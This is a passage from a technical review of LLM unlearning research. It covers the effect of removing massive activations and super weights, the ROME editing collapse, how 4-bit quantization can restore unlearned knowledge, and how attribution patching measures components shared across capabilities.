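Masking neurons and experts removes all of their output. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed only the extreme values. In Llama 2 7B, they set four massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. Perplexity became too large for the computer to represent, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing four activations of median size caused no drop.

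Replacing the massive activations with their average values over 100 other texts left perplexity unchanged at 5.47. So the model needs a large value in these places, but the exact value carries no information about the text. The largest one averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so replacing it with its average usually changes it by only a few percent.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated both experiments on many more models and found that the collapse is far from universal. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

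| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the values to their averages was harmless in almost every case. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. The damage tends to be worst in models whose spikes appear abruptly in the first layers, stay constant, and vanish abruptly at the end, but Gemma 7B is an exception.

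A developer working on Phi-4 or Gemma 3 12B therefore has little reason to worry about massive activations. If unlearning harms these models as much as it harms Llama 3.2 3B, something else must be the cause. They might still have other kinds of critical units, since zeroing massive activations tests for only one kind.

### Super weights chosen by spikes and by size

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the super-weight experiment in July 2026. They zeroed the weights at the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published for five models, between one and six weights per model. Perplexity rose sharply in all five. Only OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy on ARC-Easy. OLMo-1B dropped to 27.0% and Phi-3-mini to 34.3%. Zeroing a single weight reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy from 80.3% to 25.6%, which is chance level.

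The five models that survived losing their largest weights had no published coordinates. According to the paper's abstract, pruning super weights does not cause the same damage in all language models. Other studies of the same models suggest a different interpretation for most of them. The table compares the three kinds of deletion. The starting perplexities differ because the studies used different model versions and test settings.

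| Model | Largest weights zeroed (Subramanian and colleagues) | Massive activations zeroed (Owen and colleagues) | Critical neurons masked (Qin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.96 → 11.96 | 9.07 → 6,249 | 17.74 → 1.58 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.51 → 9.51 | 7.26 → 18,441 | 13.36 → 379,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.21 → 12.21 | not tested | 12.37 → 401 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.08 → 24.04 | 6.38 → 7.09 | not tested |

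Both small Llama models depend heavily on a few units, and zeroing the largest weights missed them. The same is probably true of the fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, since Qin and colleagues made DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of it collapse by masking three neurons. Gemma 2 9B is the only one of the five that another experiment suggests can do without such units. Looking for extreme activations seems to find critical weights much more reliably than looking for large weights.

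### Training only the super weights

Zeroing a weight usually changes it far more than training does, so Subramanian and colleagues also tested the effect of training only the super weights. They froze everything else in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B and trained between 100 and 8,192 selected weights on ARC-Easy questions. Accuracy fell from 60.65% in OLMo-1B and 73.3% in OLMo-7B to about 25% in both. Also training the immediate neighbours of each selected weight, up to 36,864 weights in all, didn't help.

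Two controls on OLMo-1B used the same down matrices. Training 4,096 random positions raised accuracy to 64.18%, and LoRA raised it to 68.77%. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen matrix, which shifts all its entries in a coordinated way. So neither the small number of trained weights nor the choice of matrix explains the failure. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that training these weights alone breaks their relationship to the rest of the layer. Training changed them by 8.19% on average, and more than a third of the changes exceeded 10%.

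The result is less specific to super weights than it sounds, because the paper is inconsistent about which weights were trained. The results describe them as the largest weights, while the limitations section refers to the coordinates from Yu and colleagues, who list only two for OLMo-1B. At least 98 of the 100 weights in the smallest set must therefore have been chosen another way, most likely by size. The collapse could come from the two critical weights or from large weights in general, and training the same set without those two would show which. The control with random positions also used only one random seed.

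Another of their experiments provides little evidence about super weights, although they draw a conclusion from it. They trained LoRA on the attention matrices and froze the positions whose row and column numbers matched those of super weights in the down matrices. Accuracy hardly changed, at 66.50% against 66.88% in OLMo-1B. But these are different matrices, so the same pair of numbers identifies unrelated weights. Only the row numbers of the attention output matrix have the same meaning, because that matrix writes to the same channels as the down matrix. LoRA on attention leaves the super weights unchanged whether or not those positions are frozen.

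A developer who unlearns with LoRA on the attention matrices leaves every weight in the down matrices unchanged. Any damage that follows cannot come from altered super weights there, though it could come from altered inputs to those weights.

### How one edit could break a whole model

Model editing provides the clearest case of the first token's odd behaviour causing problems for a practical method. Rank-one model editing (ROME) rewrites one fact by changing a down matrix in one layer. It was designed to replace facts, but researchers have also used it for unlearning. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reported that a single ROME edit could push perplexity above 1,000 in each of three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B), though most edits did no such harm.

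ROME treats the matrix W as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the subject of the fact, such as "the United States". The new value v* is a vector that makes the model produce the new answer. To store the pair while disturbing other memories as little as possible, ROME adds this update to W:

Δ = (v* − W·k) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. When k is the same vector throughout, the denominator is positive and measures how large k is relative to those keys.

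Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the published code instead used two versions of the subject's key. In some places it used an average over several prompts with random text in front, and in others it used the key from the bare prompt. The denominator therefore combined two different vectors. If they point in sufficiently different directions, it can come close to zero and make the update enormous.

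*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) identified the same error and explained why only some facts trigger it. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The bare key therefore came from the first token, whose activations differ from those of later tokens, while the averaged key came from the same word at later positions. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for harmful edits and 9.60 for normal ones. The numerator was about twice as large for harmful edits, so the typical harmful update was roughly 500 times the size of a normal one.

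Putting text in front of the subject made the subject's key ordinary again. Llama and Mistral models usually avoid the collapse because they add a special token at the start of every input, which takes the first position. Yang and colleagues found that these models also collapse without that token. The researchers found nothing unusual about the first token in T5's encoder, where it can also attend to later tokens.

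Using the averaged key everywhere prevented the collapse. In GPT-2 XL, the worst perplexity after a harmful edit fell from 26,085 to 70.7, compared with 68.8 before any edit. But the new fact often failed to appear, because the test prompt still began with the subject and produced the odd key. Only 5.19% of these edits worked in GPT-2 XL. Yang and colleagues raised this to 100% by also putting random text in front of the test prompts.

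Gupta and colleagues also tried the opposite repair, using the bare key everywhere, and it worked too. The harm therefore came from combining the bare key with an ordinary key in one formula, not from editing with a first-token key. Over 5,000 consecutive edits, the corrected method no longer caused a sudden collapse in GPT-J, but updates still grew and performance gradually declined. This slower decline needs another explanation, such as damage through ordinary shared directions.

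Yang and colleagues did not explain why the harmful edits in Llama 2 7B all had subjects ending in a period. Only 21 of the 21,919 facts in the dataset had such subjects. The 2024 work by Sun and colleagues offers a likely reason. In this model, massive activations appear at the first token and at the first period or newline. When the prompt stands alone, the period in the subject is the first one, so a massive activation appears there. Random text placed before the prompt usually contains a period, so the massive activation would appear at that period instead and leave the subject with an ordinary key. The two keys would then differ, as they do for a one-token subject in GPT-2 XL.

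The same reasoning explains why those 21 edits did not break Mistral 7B. Its spikes appear at periods in general, so both keys would come from spike tokens. This is an inference from two papers. Comparing the keys with and without a period in the added text would be an easy way to check it.

The ROME collapse did involve a high-magnitude unit, but the edit didn't delete or weaken it. The unusual first token exposed an error in the formula, which produced an update so large that it dominated the matrix's output for every text. Using one kind of key throughout fixed the problem without a list of protected weights. A developer who saw only the sudden, general collapse could easily have mistaken its cause.

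### Why deletion doesn't settle the cause

Deletion experiments show that some models depend on certain units, but not that those units are responsible for the damage from unlearning. To show that, one would also need evidence that unlearning changes the units, that it changes them enough to matter, and that this change accounts for the loss.

Small changes to a spike may do little. In the earlier example with 4,096 channels, normalization turned spike values of 2,000 and 1,000 into about 57 and 29. If unlearning shrank both values tenfold, they would still normalize to about 55 and 28, and the normalized values of the ordinary channels would rise only from 0.03 to 0.3. The attention heads would receive nearly the same vector. An update would have to almost eliminate the spike, or alter the proportions between its channels, to change their input at that token much.

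The selective-training result suggests the opposite, since changes averaging 8% ruined OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. But the changes covered at least a hundred weights at once, and many of those weights may also affect ordinary tokens. Neither this result nor the calculation shows how far an actual unlearning run moves the spikes.

Changing these units can also cause only mild damage. Masking three of the four critical neurons in Llama 3.2 1B raised perplexity by at most about 40%, which a developer could easily mistake for the ordinary side effects of unlearning. So a developer can't identify the cause from the amount of damage alone.

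At least one unlearning method takes precautions against damaging everything at once. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) train a model to stop producing its original feed-forward outputs on hazardous text, but they skip the special token at the start because breaking its representation would disrupt all texts, including harmless ones. This precaution is sensible for a method that directly targets internal activations. It doesn't show that a method with a loss on the model's final predictions would disturb that token, and Sondej and Yang attribute most collateral damage to common representations.

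The experiment closest to a direct test is by Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They made Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo-7B unlearn well-known concepts such as Harry Potter, ten per model, using two training methods. Then they put parts of the original model back, five layers at a time, to find where the forgetting came from. They scored recovery as

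1 − (distance from the original outputs after restoring) / (distance before restoring)

so 0 means that nothing came back and 1 that the outputs fully matched the original model's. Restoring the down matrices gave less than 0.001, whichever layers they chose. Restoring the neurons' activations in the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring activations and attention outputs together gave more than 0.9. The unlearning had changed how the model retrieved the knowledge and left the contents of the down matrices largely alone.

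OLMo-7B's super weights are in its down matrices, so some of the restored groups of layers must have included them, and the model still didn't recover the target knowledge. This is half of the evidence needed about shared units, because Hong and colleagues did not measure whether restoring the down matrices improved general ability.

With each round of unlearning in the study, answers about the target changed and answers to unrelated questions drifted further from the originals. This gradual drift fits broad sharing better than it fits a sudden failure of a few units. The study measured drift with BLEU, which compares wording, so some of it may be harmless rephrasing.

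In *SAGE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) repaired models after unlearning. They ran a small sample of retained text through the original model and recorded the directions along which each matrix's inputs were strongest. Then they shrank the unlearning update along those directions, more for stronger ones, and rescaled what remained to keep the forgetting effective. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, Llama 3.2 3B unlearned 5% of the authors with NPO, and its score for reproducing answers about the others fell from 0.885 to 0.140. The repair raised that score to 0.543, while the score on the forgotten authors went from 0.060 to 0.057.

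So much of this damage was reversible without undoing the forgetting, in a model that collapses when its massive activations are set to zero. One would expect this if unlearning had disturbed the spikes, but also if the removed capability shared components with many others. Zhang and colleagues shrank the update along all of the strongest input directions, which may well include those of the spike tokens along with many ordinary ones.

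### The restoration test

A more selective version of this repair could distinguish between the explanations. A developer would make the model unlearn a capability in the usual way, then restore only the spike-producing weights to their original values. If general ability returns and the target stays forgotten, changing those weights caused the damage. If general ability barely recovers, changes to other weights caused it. No published study appears to have done this.

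The weights with the largest values are a poor choice for restoration, as the failed deletions in Llama 3.2 show. The developer should record the original model's activations, find the neurons that write the spikes, and restore their rows in the gate and up matrices and their entries in the down matrices, since all three determine the spikes. The developer should also restore the late blocks that cancel the spikes.

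Copying original values is also safer than retraining. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning to recover related knowledge also brings back the removed knowledge, because the two share directions. A repair by retraining could therefore succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the spikes.

The result would be a share of the lost ability:

share recovered = (score after restoring − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

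If a model scored 60 originally, 45 after unlearning and 57 after restoring, the restored weights would account for 80% of the loss. The developer should calculate this separately for perplexity, tasks with long answers, and subjects near and far from the target, because the expert-pruning results show how much these can differ. The same calculation for the forget set would show whether the target capability had come back.

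One control would restore the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same matrices, and another would restore weights that unlearning had changed by similar amounts. Without these controls, it would be unclear whether a small improvement came from restoring the spike-producing weights or would have come from undoing any part of the update. It would also help to copy the unlearned values of the spike-producing weights into the original model, which should reproduce the damage if these weights cause it.

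Even a complete list of weights could miss the problem, because unlearning may change the input to the block that writes the spike. The developer can cover this case by setting the spikes to their average values from the original model while the unlearned model runs. Experiments by Sun and colleagues in 2024 showed that averages are good enough. If general ability returns only with this second repair, unlearning disturbed the spikes through changes further upstream.

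If both repairs fail, the damage may be in the attention heads, since unlearning can also alter the key and query matrices that turn a spike into a sink. Measuring how much attention the first token receives before and after unlearning would show whether this happened.

The test would be stronger with two models that differ in sensitivity. Llama 3.2 3B collapses when its massive activations are set to zero, while Phi-4 barely changes. Suppose both suffer similar losses from unlearning. If restoring the massive activations improves performance in Llama but not in Phi-4, developers would need different protection for different models. If it helps neither, they can stop protecting a handful of weights and concentrate on the directions that the target shares with other knowledge.

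## What quantization teaches about protecting or eliminating outliers

Quantization saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Engineers working on it encountered high-magnitude units before most unlearning researchers did, because one extreme value can ruin the precision of all the values stored with it. Some of their remedies protect the extreme values, some spread them out, and others prevent them from forming during training. Later work on quantization found that rounding a model's weights can bring back knowledge that unlearning had removed.

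### How one large value distorts the rest

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, rounds every number in a group to a multiple of a fixed step. With N bits, the step is

step = largest absolute value / (2^(N−1) − 1)

so there are 127 steps on each side of zero with 8 bits and seven with 4 bits. Suppose a group holds 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and 60. At 8 bits the step is 60/127, or about 0.47, and the three small values become 0.47, −0.47 and 0.94. Without the 60, the step would be about 0.006, and all three would be correct to within 0.003. At 4 bits with the 60 included, the step is 8.6 and all three become zero.

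Outlier features and massive activations cause this trouble when engineers round activations. Many systems, and most tests of unlearning, round only the weights. In those cases, the largest weight in each group sets the size of the rounding step.

### Protecting, rescaling and rotating

The most direct remedy is to store the outliers precisely and round everything else. *PreQuant* (2023) traces this idea to Park and colleagues in 2018, and LLM.int8() applies it to outlier features. In unlearning, the equivalent is to freeze the weights that produce the extreme values. But protecting a value from rounding doesn't require freezing it. *PreQuant* returns the outliers to high precision and then fine-tunes only those, which would make little sense if every change to them ruined the model.

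In 2019, Zhao and colleagues proposed another method, which duplicates an outlier channel and halves the values in both copies. An outlier of 60 becomes two channels of 30, and the quantization step falls by half. If an edit deleted one of the copies, the model would still keep half of the value.

SmoothQuant moves part of an activation's scale into the weights that read it. If a channel holds 60 and a weight of 0.01 multiplies it, the product is 0.6. Dividing the channel by 60 and multiplying the weight by 60 leaves the product unchanged, at 1 × 0.6. The activations are now easy to round, but the weight of 0.6 may be the largest in its group and make the other weights harder to round. SmoothQuant therefore moves only part of the scale.

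Rotation spreads an extreme value over many channels. If R is a rotation matrix, then

W·x = (W·Rᵀ)·(R·x)

so a model can store the rotated weights and work with rotated activations without any change in its output. One rotation of the example turns 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and 60 into 30.5, −29.2, −30.3 and 30.0. The 8-bit step is now 0.24. Rounding these values and rotating them back gives 0.48, −0.24, 0.72 and 60.04, so the three small values are closer to the originals than before. The benefit grows with the number of channels. In a model with 4,096 channels, a rotation can spread a single value of 60 into pieces of about 60/64, or 0.94. RMSNorm doesn't interfere, because a rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged, provided that the engineer first folds the learned scales into the next matrices. QuaRot, which Ashkboos and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses rotations of this kind.

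Rescaling and rotating a model, before any rounding, leave its outputs unchanged. The size of a single channel or weight therefore depends partly on how the model is parameterized. A developer who smooths or rotates a model after listing its high-magnitude units has to list them again, and a test that looks for one extreme channel may find nothing in the rotated model. The rotated model still depends on the spike, so deleting the direction that now carries it would do the same harm as deleting the spike channel in the original.

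### Training models that never form outliers

Dettmers and colleagues reported in 2022 that outlier features become systematic in models of about 6.7 billion parameters, which made them look like a consequence of scale. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) attributed them instead to particular training methods. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) supported that view. OPT 6.7B, one of the models behind the earlier belief, degrades a lot when quantized, but the much larger Command-R 35B tolerates even simple rounding. Mistral 7B also behaves far better than OPT, apart from sporadic outlier activations.

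Ease of quantization is a poor guide to how safely a developer can edit a model, though. When Owen and colleagues set massive activations to zero, OPT 6.7B performed as well as before, but Mistral 7B collapsed completely. Quantization and editing are probably sensitive to different units. A channel that is large at every token makes rounding less accurate throughout a text, while a spike at one token affects the rounding of few values but may control many attention heads.

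Attempts to prevent outliers mostly target softmax, which forces each head to put its attention somewhere. In 2023 Bondarenko and colleagues proposed a clipped softmax, which stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1, so that a head can give a token exactly zero attention. The original version did not suit causal models, which predict each token only from earlier ones. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) modified it so that causal models could also train successfully without outliers.

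Gated attention leaves softmax alone and lets the model turn down a head's output afterwards. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form. For head h and normalized input x,

gated output = σ(x·W_h) × (ordinary output of head h)

where W_h is a learned set of weights and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the gate is 0.02, the head adds only 2% of what it otherwise would, so it no longer needs a sink in order to do nothing.

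*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compared several versions of gated attention, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) summarizes the main measurements. Giving each head a separate gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. When all heads shared one gate score, the activations shrank but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. Sun and colleagues found that input-dependent gates removed most sinks, while gates that were constant or depended only on a token's position or identity left strong sinks.

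These gains don't seem to reduce the model's quality. Sun and colleagues saw little change in perplexity with the better gates. On RULER, a test of long-text ability, the gated model in the 2025 study scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens, well beyond its training length, compared with 31.7 for the ungated one. Su and colleagues also report in their survey that gating reduces the loss from quantization.

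Other approaches change the normalization or the optimizer. Sun and colleagues trained models with rearranged normalization and found that the spikes shrank but the sinks hardly changed. Outlier-safe pretraining, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2025 for 4-bit models, changes both the optimizer and the normalization.

### A by-product that trained models depend on

Outliers therefore look like a by-product of model design. A language model can do without them if it has another way to switch off an attention head. The proof that softmax attention needs sinks for some tasks is consistent with this, because it covers only softmax without a gate. The evidence is limited because the gated model in the 2025 study had 15 billion parameters and the long-context test stopped at 128,000 tokens.

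Such designs don't help a developer whose trained model already depends on outliers. Su and colleagues list lightweight ways to adapt existing models as a direction for future research.

No one appears to have published a test of whether capabilities are easier to remove from models without outliers. A good test would be to train two models on the same data, one with gates and one without, remove the same capability from both until they perform equally badly on it, and compare the damage to their other capabilities. If high-magnitude units cause most of the damage, the gated model should be damaged much less. If broad sharing of components causes it, the damage should be about equal, since gates don't separate the components used for virology from those used for immunology.

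Rotation allows an experiment that takes less compute, because it needs no pretraining. A developer could unlearn the same target in a model and in a rotated copy of it. The two would behave identically at first, but training would change them differently because Adam, the usual optimizer, scales the update for each weight separately. Less damage in the rotated copy would suggest that the concentration of extreme values in single channels contributes to the damage. Equal damage would not rule out the spikes as a cause, because the rotated model still depends on them.

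### How rounding undoes an edit

Suppose the quantization step is 0.1 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so quantization erases the change. If this happens to nearly all the weights, quantizing the unlearned model produces almost the same model as quantizing the original, and the removed knowledge returns.

Changing a weight affects its rounded value only if the weight crosses the midpoint between two quantization levels. With levels 0.1 apart, a change from 0.349 to 0.351 moves the rounded value from 0.3 to 0.4, while a change from 0.26 to 0.34 leaves it at 0.3. If weights lie evenly between the midpoints, the chance that a small change crosses one is the size of the change divided by the spacing between levels, so a change of 0.02 has a 20% chance. Rounding therefore erases most small changes and enlarges the rest to the full 0.1.

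Unlearning usually changes a model's weights very little, because developers use low learning rates and a retain loss to protect other abilities. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, compared Llama 2 7B before and after unlearning a set of news articles. The weights changed by an average of 0.00003, and 83% did not change at all. The largest change was 0.0165, while adjacent values in their 4-bit format were 0.268 apart. More than 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same 4-bit value as before.

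Such tiny changes can remove knowledge because they add up. If 4,000 weights feeding one neuron each move by 0.001 in the right direction, and each weight's input has size 1, the neuron's total input changes by 4.

Outliers make the problem worse. Mishra and Mehreen got such a large step because they computed it from the range of weights across the whole model, so the most extreme weights set the precision for all the others. Practical quantizers use smaller groups, but the largest weight in each group still sets the step for the rest. If that weight is 0.07, the 4-bit step is 0.01, and adding a weight of 0.7 to the group raises the step to 0.1. A model without outlier weights should therefore keep more of an edit after quantization, though this prediction also needs testing.

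### The 2024 finding

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, first showed how severe the effect could be. They used MUSE, a benchmark whose two tasks are removing knowledge of BBC news articles and of the Harry Potter novels. Unlearning methods with some protection for knowledge meant to be kept left an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. At 8 bits, where the rounding step is about one sixteenth as large, the models behaved almost as they did at full precision. GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, brought back about as much target knowledge as round-to-nearest.

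The table gives the scores on the Harry Potter task for gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set. All three columns measure how closely the model's text matches the correct text. The retain set comes from a fan wiki about the novels.

| Model | Continuing passages from the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
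| Original, 4-bit | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Unlearned, full precision | 13.0 | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| Unlearned, 8-bit | 12.4 | 10.1 | 35.1 |
| Unlearned, 4-bit | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |

Quantization undid the forgetting and also most of the collateral damage. In the news task, the same method cut Llama 2 7B's score on retained questions from 55.2 to 23.1. Quantizing the resulting model to 4 bits raised the score to 45.8, close to the quantized original's 48.2.

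In round-to-nearest quantization, the largest weight in each group sets the step size, so any change to that weight survives rounding. A super weight is probably the largest in its group. If changes to super weights had caused the damage, it should have survived too, but most of it disappeared. The damage in these runs apparently came from many small changes to other weights. Broad sharing predicts this, although small changes could also have disturbed a spike by acting together, and questions about retained news articles are only a narrow test of general ability.

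Gradient ascent with no retain loss, by contrast, reduced every score to zero, and the scores stayed at zero after 4-bit quantization. Its changes were evidently too large for rounding to undo.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called SURE, which uses a higher learning rate but updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. In the Harry Potter example, SURE reduced the 4-bit score for continuing the novels from 75.6 to 16.4. It also reduced the score on retained questions from 51.3 to 35.5, because changes large enough to survive rounding are also large enough to damage other knowledge.

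### Attempts to make forgetting survive

In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue instead that unlearning leaves the model in a sharp minimum, where almost any change to the weights can undo the forgetting. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding errors would help to separate the two explanations. If sharpness is the main cause, the noise should also bring the knowledge back. The recovery of retained abilities favours the simpler account, that rounding returns the weights to their original values, because there is little reason to expect random changes to restore those abilities.

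Their method rounds a small set of sensitive weights during unlearning, so that training has to produce forgetting that works with those weights rounded. It also restricts updates to layers that affect the forget set much more than the retain set. These are 4-bit results for the news task with Llama 2 7B, again using gradient ascent with a KL penalty:

| Model | Questions about forgotten articles | Questions about retained articles |
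|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| With SURE | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| With the method of Wang and colleagues | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Retrained without the forgotten articles | 36.0 | 46.5 |

Both remedies bring forgetting to about the level of a model that never saw the articles. The newer one does less damage, but still leaves the model nearly eight points below a retrained one on retained questions.

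Concentrating the update in fewer weights is a common strategy. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) changes only selected layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, 5.6% of the weights it updated moved by at least half a 4-bit step, compared with 0.7% of all weights for gradient ascent on the full model. If a method updates only 1% of a model's weights, 5.6% of those is far fewer weights than 0.7% of the whole model. Any advantage must come from larger changes in places that matter more to the target. Even so, the model's score for reproducing forgotten text roughly doubled after 4-bit quantization.

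*TULIP* (2026) appears to be a counterexample. Its very narrow edit, along a single direction, outperformed the other methods in its comparison at 8 bits but weakened at 4 bits, and the paper suggests that the edit was too localized to survive. But an edit along one direction may be spread over thousands of weights and change each of them very little.

LoRA allows higher learning rates, so it should produce larger changes. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, merged the trained LoRA matrices into Llama 2 7B before rounding. With NPO on the Harry Potter task, the 4-bit score on retained questions was 58.1, compared with 50.2 for ordinary training. The study provides less evidence about whether LoRA prevents forgotten material from returning, because its ordinary baselines didn't show the 2024 failure. Their scores on the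 material to be forgotten mostly stayed level or fell at 4 bits, and several had forgotten little to begin with.

QUAIL requires the unlearned model's outputs on forget examples to differ from the original model's by a minimum margin. Mishra and Mehreen argue that this requires weight changes large enough to survive rounding. But many tiny changes can together produce a large difference in output, which is how unlearning works with such small changes. Consistent with this, the 4-bit model's score for continuing forgotten articles in their news task was 24.4 without the margin and between 24.2 and 37.0 with it, depending on the settings.

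Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, report that no method they tried combined strong forgetting, good retention and resistance to 4-bit rounding, but their evidence is weak. In their simulation, rounding to 8 bits reduced accuracy on the questions the model was meant to forget to exactly zero for every method, including one that had still answered 64% of them correctly. Rounding to 8 bits normally changes little, so the simulation was probably at fault. They also saw no recovery of forgotten knowledge when they merged their LoRA updates into the model and used a standard 4-bit format. Their own method met their durability standard but left the model with 4.5% accuracy on retained questions, compared with 52% after gradient ascent.

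Other results are more encouraging. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), quantization to 4 bits raised the score on questions about forgotten news articles from 19.4 to 28.8, still below a retrained model's 35.4. *KUDA* (2026) tested unlearning of hazardous knowledge on WMDP and found that quantization to 4 or 8 bits did not consistently restore it, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. Quantization therefore does not inevitably cause the 2024 failure, which is a risk of particular methods and settings.

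A low score after quantization can also be misleading. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) points out that rounding can impair a model's writing, which lowers its overlap with the correct answers regardless of how much knowledge it retains. Testing the quantized original alongside the quantized unlearned model shows how much of a drop comes from rounding alone.

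Developers should run these tests on the version they plan to release and, if they publish the weights, on the formats other people are likely to use. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, tests round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ separately because they round differently. It also records the group size and the sample text, and excludes examples related to the target from that text so that any recovered knowledge must come from the model itself.

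## Measuring how much the target shares with other capabilities

A developer can estimate how many components a capability shares with others before changing any weights. One way is to temporarily disable the neurons that matter most for virology and test the model on history. If this ruins its history answers, removing virology will probably ruin them too. The developer can also compare which neurons matter most for different tasks, or compare the model's activations on the forget set and the retain set. Researchers using these methods have reached very different conclusions about how separate capabilities are, largely because each method detects a different kind of sharing.

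### How attribution patching scores a neuron

Activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains, tests a neuron directly. The developer runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", which call for "are" and "is". Copying the neuron's activation from the second run into the first shows whether the original value was necessary for "are". Copying it from the first run into the second shows whether that value is enough to produce "are". Each neuron needs a separate run, and Qwen2.5-72B has about 2.4 million feed-forward neurons.

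Attribution patching estimates the effect for all neurons at once, from a run on each prompt and a backward pass to compute gradients. The score of neuron i is

scoreᵢ = (activation on original prompt − activation on alternative prompt) × gradientᵢ

where the gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes per unit of activation. If a neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the gradient is 0.3, it scores 0.45. A neuron that reacts to the plural but has no influence on the verb has a gradient near zero and scores almost nothing.

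The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with a neuron's activation. Suppose the output rises one-for-one with the activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and the swap lowers the activation from 3 to 0. The gradient at 3 is zero, so the neuron scores zero, although the swap would change the output by 1. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a common correction, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path between the two inputs. Here the gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score becomes 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct.

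### Separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) applied attribution patching to 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the paper lists the top 0.1% of feed-forward neurons, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

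The Jaccard index compares two tasks' lists of neurons by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For lists of 1,000 neurons, that means about 229 and 58 neurons in common. Two random lists would have about one in common, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

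To check that these neurons matter, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of the neurons listed for one task while the model did a second task. The replacement activations came from the second task's alternative prompts. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in that domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
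|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs, so it dominates the average. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the same-domain loss to 19.1 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

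Two controls suggest that similar wording within a domain did not produce this pattern. The first used GPT-2, which fails most of the reasoning tasks. There, the procedure separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The second control grouped the tasks automatically and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while grouping by prompt similarity scored at most 0.39.

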